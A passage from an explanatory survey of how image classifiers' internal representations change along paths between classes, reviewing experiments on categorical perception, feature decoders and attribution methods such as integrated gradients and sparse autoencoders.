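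Cats and dogs probably overlap very little, since hardly any photograph shows an animal that could be either. The p(x) term in the loss formula is then almost zero near the boundary, so stretching the representation there would hardly lower the loss. The theory gives the strongest reason to expect stretching between classes that people confuse, such as handwritten fours and nines.

The noise is also partly an idealisation, because a trained classifier usually gives the same activations each time it processes the same picture. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suggest that this acts as neural noise. But in a control experiment on MNIST in their 2020 paper, networks trained without dropout also separated the classes more strongly in deeper layers. Dropout made the increase with depth only slightly steeper, so another cause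 must contribute. One candidate is neural collapse, in which each class gathers tightly around its mean. A path between two classes then has to cover most of the distance in the section where it belongs to neither group.

The theory also doesn't determine which series of pictures counts as evenly spaced. If one relabels the positions in a series, F_cat and F_code change together and the coding cost stays the same. The speed at which the representation changes therefore depends on the path chosen and how the pictures are spaced along it.

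### Experiments on handwritten digits

In 2020, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made series of MNIST digits with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. They moved gradually from one code to another to produce pictures that changed from, say, a 4 to a 9. In a classifier with two hidden layers, the distance between the representations of neighbouring pictures was roughly constant along one such series before training. After training, it peaked clearly at the class boundary.

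They then aligned 1,650 series of 50 pictures each at the crossing point and averaged over them, using a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. All three layers had a peak at the boundary, and the peak was stronger in deeper layers.

The selection of these series limits what the average can show. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal started with 4,500 pairs of digits and kept only the series in which the two end classes had a combined probability above 95% throughout. They also dropped series whose boundary was too close to one end. The remaining 37% are the cleanest transitions between two classes. The average therefore excludes series that passed through a third class, as the detour account predicts.

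A simpler test in the same paper shows how stretching protects a network from noise. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a small network on two overlapping classes of points in a plane, added noise to its hidden activations and searched for the input that would have produced each noisy vector. Near the boundary, these inputs lay close to the original point, especially in the direction across the boundary, while within a class they spread more widely. If the activations move 5 units for each unit of change in the input, noise of size 0.5 is equivalent to an input error of 0.1. If they move only 1 unit, the same noise is equivalent to an error of 0.5 and could more easily push the input over the boundary.

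In their 2025 paper, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal measured the neural Fisher information, F_code, directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units on MNIST and added independent noise to each unit in the last hidden layer, which let them calculate F_code exactly by adding up the units' contributions. They then used a series of 31 images that changed from a 4 to a 9. After training, F_code, averaged over ten training runs, was highest near the boundary. The cosine distance had almost the same shape once rescaled, which supports its use in the earlier experiments.

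A series from a 1 to a 7 gave a similar result, as did a network with four hidden layers. Some units stayed at zero throughout, but many responded smoothly along the series, even though they were ReLUs, and changed most steeply in the transition between the classes. The peak therefore comes from many units changing at about the same place.

The MNIST test confirms the position of the peak but not its predicted height or width, because those depend on the true class probabilities, which nobody knows for handwritten digits. For three artificial Gaussian classes, where the true probabilities are known, F_code followed F_cat qualitatively and was largest at the boundaries, in the direction across them. The agreement is encouraging, but in both tests Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal added a kind of noise that suits the theory.

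### Separation without a path

An earlier model suggests that the amount of stretching depends on how different the classes were to begin with. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, made artificial stimuli from lists of N numbers, each either −1 or 1. There were two classes, and k of the numbers had a fixed value in one class and the opposite value in the other. The rest were random. If N = 10 and k = 4, four numbers identify the class and six are irrelevant.

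A network was first trained to reconstruct 1,500 stimuli without labels, then trained to classify them until it was at least 99% correct. The second stage increased the average distance between the hidden activations of different classes and reduced the average distance within each class. Both effects generally became stronger as k, the number of relevant numbers, fell. When k was high, the classes were already far apart after the unlabelled training, so learning the labels changed little. At the lowest values of k, the compression within classes continued to increase, but the added separation between them became smaller.

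These averages come from five simulations for each setting and compare stimuli regardless of their distance from the boundary. A network can move two classes apart without its representation changing faster at the boundary than elsewhere, for instance by stretching evenly along the whole direction between them. The simulations are therefore evidence for separation and compression, but not for a peak in speed at the boundary. They also suggest that classes that differ in many ways, such as cats and dogs, may need less reshaping than classes that differ in only one or two.

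### A peak caused by the format of the input

A representation can also change faster at a boundary because the input changes abruptly there. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested this in six language models of 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. He put the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and measured the distance between the activations for neighbouring numbers.

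The step from 9 to 10, where a second digit appears, was 1.42 to 2.29 times the average of the other steps. Language models tend to space numbers by their logarithms, but logarithmic spacing alone would give a ratio of only about 1.05. Around 15, where the number of digits stays the same, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07.

Cacioli also compared two descriptions of the distances between all pairs of numbers, one using only the numbers' logarithms and one that also added a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary. The second fitted better in every layer of the main analysis in all six models. Its advantage was 4 to 13 times as large around 100 as around 10.

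For temperatures, a description with a boundary between hot and cold fitted worse than one without it. Cacioli concludes that a change in input format is enough to produce the geometry of categorical perception. Only two of the six models could reliably sort one-digit numbers from longer ones, so the stretching didn't depend on the ability to name the categories.

The temperature result is weaker evidence against learned categories. Nobody had trained these models to classify temperatures as hot or cold, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory concerns classes that a network is trained to distinguish. "Hot" and "cold" also have no sharp boundary. The study, a single-author preprint, gives conflicting descriptions of how the effect changes with depth.

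Stretching can also have little effect on the output. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cacioli shifted the activations along the direction that separates one-digit from longer numbers, then measured the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger. Shifting the activations at layer 5 changed this confidence by 0.621 logits, but doing so at layer 16, where the stretching was much clearer, changed it by only 0.018. A peak in speed shows where the activations change most, but later layers may make little use of that change.

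### What this means for natural images

Of these studies, only the 2020 paper measures the change along paths between natural classes. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a network with six convolutional layers on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, reaching 95% accuracy on test images, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their generated pictures went from a dog to a cat, to another cat, to another dog and back to the first dog. This sequence included paths within each class as controls, which experiments on mixed activations often lack.

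In this experiment, the last hidden layer's response peaked only at the class boundary, while the first convolutional layers responded most to a tongue. The last convolutional layers peaked at the boundary but also responded to differences within a class. The tongue was also the largest change in pixel space, so the generator's uneven steps can't easily explain the peak in the last hidden layer.

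The evidence is still narrow. It includes only two circles of pictures, one of faces and one of whole bodies, with seven steps on each path from one animal to the next. A peak one step wide could reflect an abrupt change within that step or a steady change across that seventh of the path. The controls also don't rule out that a visible feature, such as the shape of the ears, changed at the same step as the label. The numbers study shows that a change in the input can produce a peak without any training on the categories.

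The paper offers only indirect evidence for a larger network. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal took VGG16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, and compared the distances between 1,000 pairs of images from the same class with those between 1,000 pairs from different classes. Their categoricality index is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of distances, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The index was flat across the layers of an untrained network. In the trained network, it was barely above that level in the first layers, rose with depth and was highest in the last two hidden layers. The classes therefore become more separate with depth, but the index doesn't measure how the network represents images that lie between them.

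Fast change near the boundary is therefore well supported for the late layers of small networks on easily confused digits, and plausible for the late layers of ordinary image classifiers. For early layers, the natural-image results are evidence against it. The evidence for larger classifiers is mostly that their representations separate the classes, which could happen with a sharp peak in speed, a broad peak or, in principle, no peak.

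## Turning a path through features back into images

We can calculate class scores for every vector on a path through a hidden layer, but the scores don't show what kind of picture lies between a cat and a dog. The halfway vector might match a hybrid animal, two animals side by side or nothing recognisable. To find out, researchers use a decoder, a model or optimisation procedure that produces an image from a feature vector. The decoder has to fill in many details that the features don't specify, so the resulting images depend on both the classifier and the decoder.

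### Why a feature vector has no single picture

ResNet-50 usually takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and reduces it to 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer. For any given picture, there are therefore at least 148,480 independent directions in which a small change to the pixels barely affects these activations.

Pictures with nearly the same features can show completely different things, such as a dog and a cat. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of the first until its features nearly matched those of the second. When the features came from an ordinary ResNet-50, the adjusted picture still looked almost exactly like the first photograph.

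The halfway vector is even more ambiguous. ResNet-50 computes its last hidden layer by averaging a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each describing mainly one part of the picture. If a picture shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, this average should lie roughly midway between a typical cat vector and a typical dog vector. A picture of a hybrid animal, or a picture of a cat with an imperceptible adversarial pattern added, might produce a similar vector.

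Some vectors along the path may not match any natural picture. Suppose one unit responds to pointed ears and another to floppy ears, and every real animal activates only one of them strongly. The halfway vector then has both units at half strength, a combination that no photograph produces. A decoder will usually still return a picture, which may show no sign of the mismatch.

### Adjusting pixels until the features match

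The most direct decoder is a search through pixel space. For each mixing proportion λ, Engstrom and colleagues looked for the image

x_λ = argmin_x ‖λ·R(x₁) + (1 − λ)·R(x₂) − R(x)‖,

where R gives the activations of the last hidden layer. The search starts from some picture and calculates how each pixel affects the remaining distance. It then changes all the pixels slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats this 10,000 times.

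One comparison used two ResNet-50s trained on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, including cats and dogs. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training with pixel changes of length up to 3. The adversarially trained network gave plausible in-between images without the ghostly double outlines of a pixel blend, while the ordinary network's images looked much like pixel blends.

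In the second case, the search started from pixel blends and could match the target features with changes too small to alter the picture's overall look. The blends it produced therefore show how weakly an ordinary network's features constrain the picture, but they are not evidence that cats fade into dogs in that network's representation.

A bound on how far the features can move explains why adversarial training helps. If a pixel change of length 1 can move the features by at most s, moving them by a distance D takes a pixel change of at least D/s. For D = 20, a sensitive network with s = 100 could need a change of only 0.2, whereas a network with s = 1 needs at least 20. Engstrom and colleagues found this difference when they limited how far the search could move from its starting photograph. The ordinary network's features came close to the target within a short distance, while the adversarially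 trained network's features did so only at distances much greater than 3.

Earlier methods made the images from ordinary networks look better by adding a preference for natural-looking pictures to the search. Engstrom and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell which parts of the result come from the network and which from the added preference. They avoid this problem by changing the network instead, through adversarial training, but this lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the full ImageNet from 76% to 58%. Adversarial training also moves and flattens the decision boundary, so the clear sequences may not represent what happens in an ordinary network.

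Some networks are invertible by design, so each feature vector corresponds to exactly one image. According to Engstrom and colleagues, mixing features doesn't produce meaningful in-between images even in these networks.

### From one dog breed to another through a linked generator

A second method connects the classifier's features to an existing image generator. This limits the search to images the generator can make, which excludes most imperceptible patterns. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 and StyleGAN-XL, a generator that can produce images of every ImageNet class from a single code space.

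They built the link in four steps:

1. Choose a code w and generate a picture from it.
2. Run the picture through ResNet-50 and record the activation vector r of the last hidden layer.
3. Repeat this for 5,000 correctly classified pictures per class, in several classes.
4. Fit a linear map f that predicts w from r, using least squares.

A linear map can work only if the two spaces have a similar arrangement. To check whether they do, Wehrheim and colleagues drew 100 examples from each of five random classes and repeated this 100 times. The examples clustered by class to a similar degree in both spaces, and pairs that were similar in one space tended to be similar in the other. New pictures generated from codes also showed little visible change after being converted to activations and back to pictures.

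To move a picture into another class, Wehrheim and colleagues searched for a change Δr in the activations that minimises

−o_target(r + Δr) + 0.6·o_orig(r + Δr) − 10·cos(f(r), f(r + Δr)),

where o_target and o_orig are the logits of the new and the original class. The first term raises the new class's logit and the second lowers the old one's. The third keeps the code's direction close to the original, so that the picture still shows the same individual dog. The search stops when ResNet-50 gives the generated picture the new label, or after 2,000 steps.

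Both logits are linear in the activations, so the formula's first two terms always push in the direction w_target − 0.6·w_orig, where w_target and w_orig are the two classes' weights in the final layer. The cosine is at its maximum when Δr is zero, so its gradient is zero there and the first step goes exactly in this direction. The path starts from a real activation vector and heads towards higher Chihuahua scores rather than towards any particular Chihuahua, which may lead it away from the vectors that photographs of Chihuahuas produce.

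Two sequences illustrate the result, one from a Pug to a Chihuahua and the other from a Border Collie to a Chihuahua. On these dog-breed paths, the probability jumped at the boundary while the pictures hardly changed. Distance from the original image changed smoothly under two measures, the average squared difference between pixels and LPIPS, which compares pictures using the features of a pretrained network.

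Wehrheim and colleagues also measured parts of the animals. They labelled parts such as ears and eyes in five images per class and trained a small network to find them in other generated images. They then calculated the area, brightness, texture, shape and angle of each of nine parts. In the Pug sequence, the ears grew throughout, while brightness levelled off after the boundary. In the Border Collie sequence, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the boundary.

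The smooth distance curves provide little evidence about ResNet-50, because much of the procedure tends to produce smooth changes anyway. The mapping from activations to code is linear, so if the activations move along a straight line at constant speed, the code does too. Only the generator could then make the picture change unevenly, and generators of this kind usually turn gradual changes in the code into gradual changes in the picture. The jump in probability may also come from softmax alone. The ear and brightness measurements are more informative, because they show that different visible properties change at different points along the same path.

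The method has several other limits. Wehrheim and colleagues used only generated images, and they acknowledge that generators don't capture the full diversity of real images. The two classes in each sequence are dog breeds, which share a general body plan. A link could be trained on more diverse classes, but they expect it would emphasise large-scale features over details such as ears. The method also doesn't currently work for vision transformers, because StyleGAN-XL's code space has no separate parts to match the transformers' patch vectors.

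### Generators that take features as input

A third approach trains the generator to work from features. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used an existing diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. They kept this model fixed and trained an additional network to steer it with a classifier's features.

FeatInv uses the features just before the final averaging. For ResNet-50 this is the whole 7 by 7 grid, with 100,352 numbers instead of 2,048, so the decoder also has information about where things are in the picture. The decoder produces different pictures from the same features when it starts from different noise. The differences between these pictures are details that the features don't determine, or that the decoder fails to recover from them.

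*From Pixels, Without Pre-training* trains one network both to represent pictures and to generate them. It interpolates between two photographs by rotating the representation of one towards that of the other while changing its length at a constant rate. Four of the sequences shown connect different classes. Structures from the two ends blend, but the paper cautions that the pictures in between may not show plausible objects.

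The starting noise stays the same within each sequence, so all the changes come from the representation. Fixing the noise also makes the sequence look more continuous, because new noise at every step could abruptly change details such as the pose or the background even if the representation hardly moved. The reconstructed endpoints keep the subjects of the original photographs, but colour, markings and background can differ.

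These sequences have no decision boundary because the network learned its representation without class labels. Training a linear classifier on the representations would add one. The authors trained such a classifier on a smaller version of the model to measure the quality of its representation, and it reached 72% accuracy on ImageNet, but they report only the pictures for the sequences.

*On Designing Diffusion Autoencoders for Efficient Generation and Representation Learning* (2025) moves binary codes across a linear classifier's boundary and decodes the results. To connect two images, the method flips the bits in which their codes differ, one at a time and in random order. If a linear classifier is applied to these codes, each flip changes the logit gap by a fixed amount that depends only on the bit. The order of the flips doesn't affect the final gap, but it can change when the gap reaches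 zero, so the crossing point can differ between runs that use the same two codes and the same classifier.

A generator can produce a smooth sequence of pictures between two classes without following a path through image features. In *Sphere Encoder 2*, Yue, McLeish and colleagues (2026) fixed the generator's random starting point and changed only the class input, moving it from the learned vector for one ImageNet class to the vector for another. The resulting pictures show how the generator gets from one label to another, but they could look convincing whatever happens inside a separate classifier.

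### Diffusion morphs as tests for classifiers

Some recent studies use diffusion models to make ambiguous pictures and then measure how classifiers respond. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to make pictures that fall between a duck and a rabbit. They mixed the numerical representations of the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" in proportions from 30% to 70% rabbit. They also used six values of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the text steers the picture. Ten random starting points for each combination gave 300 images.

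People and eight ImageNet classifiers judged the same pictures. For each of them, Hu and colleagues fitted the curve

P(rabbit) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(α − c))),

where α is the proportion of "rabbit" in the text mixture, c is the crossing point and β is the steepness. As with softmax, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/β of the path.

Most classifiers changed from "duck" to "rabbit" before the midpoint, while people's crossing points were closer to it. The classifiers also tended to change more sharply than people did. A second series between an elephant and a rabbit gave a similar pattern, with smaller shifts in the crossing point. Convolutional networks and vision transformers behaved similarly. AlexNet, the oldest network tested, was the main exception.

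Raising the guidance scale from 2.5 to 5 also made the duck–rabbit transition much steeper for most classifiers and for people. The classifiers stayed the same, so the difference must come from the images. Hu and colleagues suggest that the guidance scale may control how sharply the images change from one concept to the other. They leave open whether the shifted crossing points come from the classifiers or from the generated images.

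The fitted steepness also combines pictures from ten starting points, so a gentle average curve could come from ten abrupt transitions at different proportions. The calculation keeps only the probabilities for ducks and rabbits and rescales them to add up to one, so a picture with 2% for each and 96% for other classes would count as evenly balanced between duck and rabbit. The curves therefore can't show whether the path goes through a third class, as the detour account allows.

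Other studies try to generate images at the boundary directly. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses a classifier to guide a diffusion model towards images on the boundary, to study how people's judgements of them vary. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards the overlap between two classes and plots the images by their features in a classifier's last hidden layer. The images form one or more separate clusters between the two classes.

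This suggests that realistic-looking pictures can occupy the space between classes, which natural photographs seem to leave nearly empty. But the plots use UMAP and t-SNE, which reduce many dimensions to two and can distort distances and gaps. The pictures' position between the classes fits the detour account, but measurements in the original feature space would be stronger evidence.

*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) uses a classifier's logit gap to measure how far pictures emerging from noise have committed to one of two classes. The size of the measured effect depended on the classifier, but the ranking of class pairs was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between two very different classifier designs. For paths between classes, this suggests that a comparison such as "cat to dog changes more sharply than cat to truck" may carry over between classifiers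 better than any single value of sharpness. This still needs testing, because the study covers paths from noise to a picture rather than paths between classes.

### Checking what the decoder has added

The main objection to all these pictures is that their smoothness, their visible features or both may come from the decoder. A generator trained on photographs tends to return something that looks like a photograph, even for an activation vector that no photograph would produce. FeatInv also gives its diffusion model a fixed text prompt for a high-quality, detailed and professional image.

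One can test part of this objection by feeding the decoded pictures back into the classifier. If h(t) is the intended activation vector at point t and ĥ(t) is the vector that the decoded picture actually produces, the two should be close. Neukirch and colleagues ran this check on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, with three classifiers. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network and SwinV2 is a vision transformer. The table gives the typical cosine similarity between the original and re-encoded features (1 would be a perfect match) and the share of pictures that kept their top label:

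| Classifier | Features given to the decoder | Cosine similarity | Same top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | full grid | 0.40 | 63% |
| ConvNeXt | full grid | 0.61 | 76% |
| SwinV2 | full grid | 0.57 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | averaged | 0.09 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | averaged | 0.18 | 18% |
| SwinV2 | averaged | 0.14 | 23% |

Even with the full grid, the match is far from exact. A cosine of 0.40 corresponds to an angle of 66°, and the largest possible angle here is 90° because ResNet-50's feature vectors come straight out of a ReLU. Averaged features give much worse results, which matters because the change of label is easiest to calculate at the averaged layer.

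*Linking in Style* also starts from averaged ResNet-50 features, yet the cycle preserved its pictures well. This could be because Wehrheim and colleagues tested pictures that StyleGAN-XL had generated, from classes they had used to fit the link, while Neukirch and colleagues tested photographs from all 1,000 classes. *Linking in Style* also compares codes and pictures rather than activation vectors, so its test doesn't show how closely the final picture reproduces the original features.

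Checking whether a decoded picture keeps its label is a weak test of whether it reflects a particular classifier's features. When Neukirch and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on pictures decoded from SwinV2's features, its top label matched in 77% of cases, compared with 63% for pictures decoded from ResNet-50's own features. This is probably because the SwinV2 pictures were closer to the original photographs, so most good classifiers would label them correctly.

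On a path between classes, it would help to track how far the re-encoded vectors have moved from the first end a towards the other end b:

progress = (ĥ(t) − a)·(b − a) / ‖b − a‖².

Here a and b are the vectors obtained by decoding the endpoints into images and re-encoding them, so that errors at the ends don't distort the scale. On a straight path, a faithful decoder gives a progress of about 0.5 at the midpoint. A value of 0.1 there would mean that the decoder had returned an image the classifier represents almost as an ordinary cat.

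If progress jumps, the pixel distance between neighbouring pictures helps show whether the decoder or the classifier caused the jump, as it does for peaks in representation speed.

The adjusted photographs that Engstrom and colleagues made with an ordinary network would pass this check, because they have almost exactly the intended features, but they show the wrong subject. A useful decoded picture has to look natural as well as match the features, and meeting that second requirement again depends on the decoder's training data.

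Re-encoding also can't separate visible traits that the generator tends to change together. Suppose StyleGAN-XL always gives a dog larger ears when its fur becomes more like a Chihuahua's, while ResNet-50 responds only to the fur. The ears would grow along the whole path and the re-encoded features would match, even though the ears had no effect on the label. Testing whether the ears matter would require changing them separately from the fur.

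## Which features account for the change of label

Many features change along a path from a cat to a dog, but only some affect the label. In the last hidden layer, a short calculation gives each feature's contribution exactly. A similar rule holds for earlier layers and pixels, but the contributions it gives depend on the path.

### An exact split in the last layer

In the last hidden layer, the logit gap is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract the gap at the cat, a, from the gap at the dog, b:

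g(b) − g(a) = Σᵢ (w_cat,i − w_dog,i)·(bᵢ − aᵢ).

Each feature contributes its weight difference times its change in activation. Suppose a network has only four features, and the constants for the two classes differ by 0.4:

| Feature | Weight difference | Activation for the cat | Activation for the dog | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 2 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| Long muzzle | −1.5 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
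| Fur texture | −0.4 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Sofa | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The contributions add up to −10, which takes the gap from 6 to −4. Fur texture changes the most, but its weights for the two classes are similar, so it contributes only a third as much as the ears. The sofa in the dog picture counts towards "cat", perhaps because the training set had more cats than dogs on sofas.

Each feature's contribution is the same for every path through this layer between the same two vectors. On a straight path, each feature's share of the change before the crossing point also equals its share of the whole change.

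### The rule for earlier layers and pixels

In earlier layers the gap is not a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the gradient takes the place of the weight difference. Over a small step, each feature changes the gap by its gradient times its own change. Adding up the steps along a path x(t) gives

g(x(1)) − g(x(0)) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂xᵢ)·xᵢ′(t) dt.

The integral for feature i is that feature's contribution to the change. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) extends this rule to the units of an intermediate layer when the path runs through the input space. The path can therefore be a series of realistic pictures, and the contributions of hidden features can still be calculated. If the integral stops where the label switches, it excludes all later changes.

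The best-known version is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It uses the straight line from a baseline x′ to an input x:

creditᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

F is the network's output for one class, and the baseline for pictures is usually a black image, so the credits explain one picture's score. Using the cat photograph as the baseline, the dog photograph as x and the logit gap as F gives the credits for a straight path from cat to dog. The calculation takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

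Using only the gradient at the end of the path can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x caused the whole rise. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 2 correctly gives x a credit of 1. The same problem could occur for a photograph deep inside the "dog" region if the gap has levelled off there.

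### Why the credit depends on the path

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs of g = x₁x₂ equal t, which runs from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which equals t, so the credit of x₁ is ∫₀¹ t dt = ½. The credit of x₂ is also ½.

If x₁ moves first, x₂ is still 0 while x₁ rises to 1, so g stays at 0 and x₁ gets no credit. Then x₂ rises and takes g from 0 to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ moves first, x₁ gets all the credit. A network that responds to a dog's muzzle only when it also detects a dog's ears would behave this way.

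Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the function min(x₁, x₂) as the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x₁ is the smaller number, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, from cost-sharing research, instead changes one input at a time and averages over every possible order, which gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

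They do prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles. Later work found counterexamples to some of the paper's other uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give four sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

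These proofs don't show that the straight line is a natural route between two photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues object that Shapley–Shubik mixes parts of two inputs into combinations unlike anything in the training data, which could produce false credits. The same objection applies to the midpoint of a straight line from a cat photograph to a dog photograph, where the two images are overlaid at half strength. A generator's path avoids the overlay, but its credits depend on which features the generator changes together.

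### Scoring concepts for a pair of classes

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) used integrated gradients to calculate how much each of ten "concepts" contributed to the logit gap between two ImageNet classes. They described each activation vector in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 as a sum of these concepts, which are directions that they extracted automatically from pictures of one class.

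One example compares beagles with English foxhounds, which the network often confuses. One of the beagle concepts pushed the network towards "foxhound". Another mattered a great deal for recognising beagles in general but much less for telling them from foxhounds. Several concepts raised the logits of both classes, so their effects on the difference between the two logits partly cancelled. Between beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses less, more concepts clearly pushed it towards "beagle".

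To test the ranking, Visser and colleagues removed the two top-ranked concepts from the activations for 202 pairs of classes. This moved the gap further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. The ranking also did better than one based on each concept's importance to a single class, especially for concepts that favoured the other class. They advise caution about the exact size of the scores, because ten concepts only roughly reproduce the activations.

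The baseline in these experiments is a vector with no concepts, so the scores explain why the network prefers "beagle" for a given picture, not what changes between that beagle and a particular foxhound. Using the foxhound's concepts as the baseline would explain that change, and it would require only multiplication because the gap is linear in this layer.

### Visible attributes near the boundary

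Other methods look for visible attributes that move a picture across the boundary. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, searched the code space of an autoencoder in four steps:

1. Encode the picture and find the nearest training pictures of the other class.
2. Locate a boundary point on the line to each of them by repeated halving, and keep the nearest one.
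3. Generate points around it that vary the attributes of interest, and record the classifier's label for each.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts these labels from the attributes.

The model's coefficients show how much each attribute matters at that part of the boundary. To check them against a known answer, Vlassopoulos and colleagues generated pictures of flowers from five numbers, such as petal length and colour, and assigned the classes using two linear rules. A small network learned the classes with 98.75% accuracy. Over 50 test pictures, the coefficients had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the nearer rule, compared with 0.57 for an adapted version of LIME, a popular method that samples around the picture instead of the boundary.

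They then trained a network to separate smiling women from everyone else in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Besides sex and smiling, the network's label depended on whether the mouth was open and whether the picture was blurred. For these photographs, moving in the method's direction reached the boundary after a distance of 2.0 in code space, compared with 2.1 for the LIME version, so sampling at the boundary helped little. Both tests excluded pictures whose label changed when the autoencoder reconstructed them, about one in ten.

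*Explaining in Style* (2021) describes StylEx, which finds attributes without being given a list of them. StylEx is a StyleGAN2 generator trained together with a classifier so that its pictures keep the details the classifier uses. A search then changes the numbers in the generator's code one at a time and selects those that most affect the chosen class's logit. For cats and dogs, the search found attributes such as an open mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or dropped ears.

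People matched examples of the same cat/dog attribute correctly 93% of the time, compared with 65% for attributes from an earlier method. The second test measured how many of 1,000 pictures changed their label when up to ten attributes changed:

| Classifier | Standard generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
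| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |

For cats and dogs, it took 40 attributes to change the label of 94% of the pictures. The change from "cat" to "dog" therefore seems to depend on many small differences that add up, at least in this generator's code. Small effects also added up in one leaf picture, where three attributes each had little effect but changing all three switched the label.

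StylEx changes one coordinate of the code at a time instead of moving along a straight line, so the credit an attribute gets can depend on which attributes have already changed, as in the example with x₁x₂.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual activations in a hidden layer often have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

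h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features in any one picture. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this method to vision transformers and treats each feature as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

In the last hidden layer, the exact split also applies to these features. Feature j contributes (w_cat − w_dog)·dⱼ times its change in strength, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error contributes the rest. If the features account for −8.5 of a total change of −10, the other −1.5 comes from the reconstruction error and can't be attributed to any feature.

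The number of features that change seems to depend on how similar the classes are. For a vision transformer, *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports an overlap of about 0.38 between the features for "bowl" and "plate" and almost none between those for unrelated classes. A path from a bowl to a plate could therefore keep many features, while a path between unrelated classes would have to replace nearly all of them.

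Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the last hidden layers of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both of which classified Imagenette, a set of ten very different ImageNet classes. The ResNet-18 classified a picture containing both a church and a golf ball as "church". Either suppressing the main church feature or strengthening the golf ball feature changed the label to "golf ball". On the test set, suppressing the church feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other classes almost unaffected.

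Flovik also increased the suppression gradually, and accuracy on churches stayed the same at first and then dropped sharply. This fits the threshold account, since the church logit can fall steadily while the label changes only when another logit overtakes it.

One feature was enough to change the label here, whereas StylEx needed dozens of attributes for most cats and dogs. The classes in Imagenette look very different from one another, and the example picture already contained the object for the new label. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes and finer distinctions between them, Flovik found that classes shared more of their main features. The edits rescale the final layer's weights rather than the feature itself, so they may weaken other features that use the same activations.

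Removing an old feature may not be enough to change a label. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) edits the features of a picture that a ResNet18 labelled "driveway" with 69% confidence. Replacing the road with a building gave "apartment building" at 22%, and replacing the building with an airplane gave "runway" at 57%. Removing the road or the building without replacing it left the label unchanged. This is a single picture, but it shows why a study of the transition should track features that appear as well as those that disappear.

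Naming the features is also error-prone. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found some features in an aircraft classifier that matched recognisable parts of planes, but others responded to several unrelated things. In vision transformers, the patch where a feature is active may not be the part of the image that activates it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tests this by starting from a blank image and adding patches back in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered much faster when patches were ranked by their estimated effect on the feature than when they were ranked by how active it was at each patch.

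None of these studies follows sparse features along a path between two classes. They compare classes or edit single pictures.

### Holding one feature still

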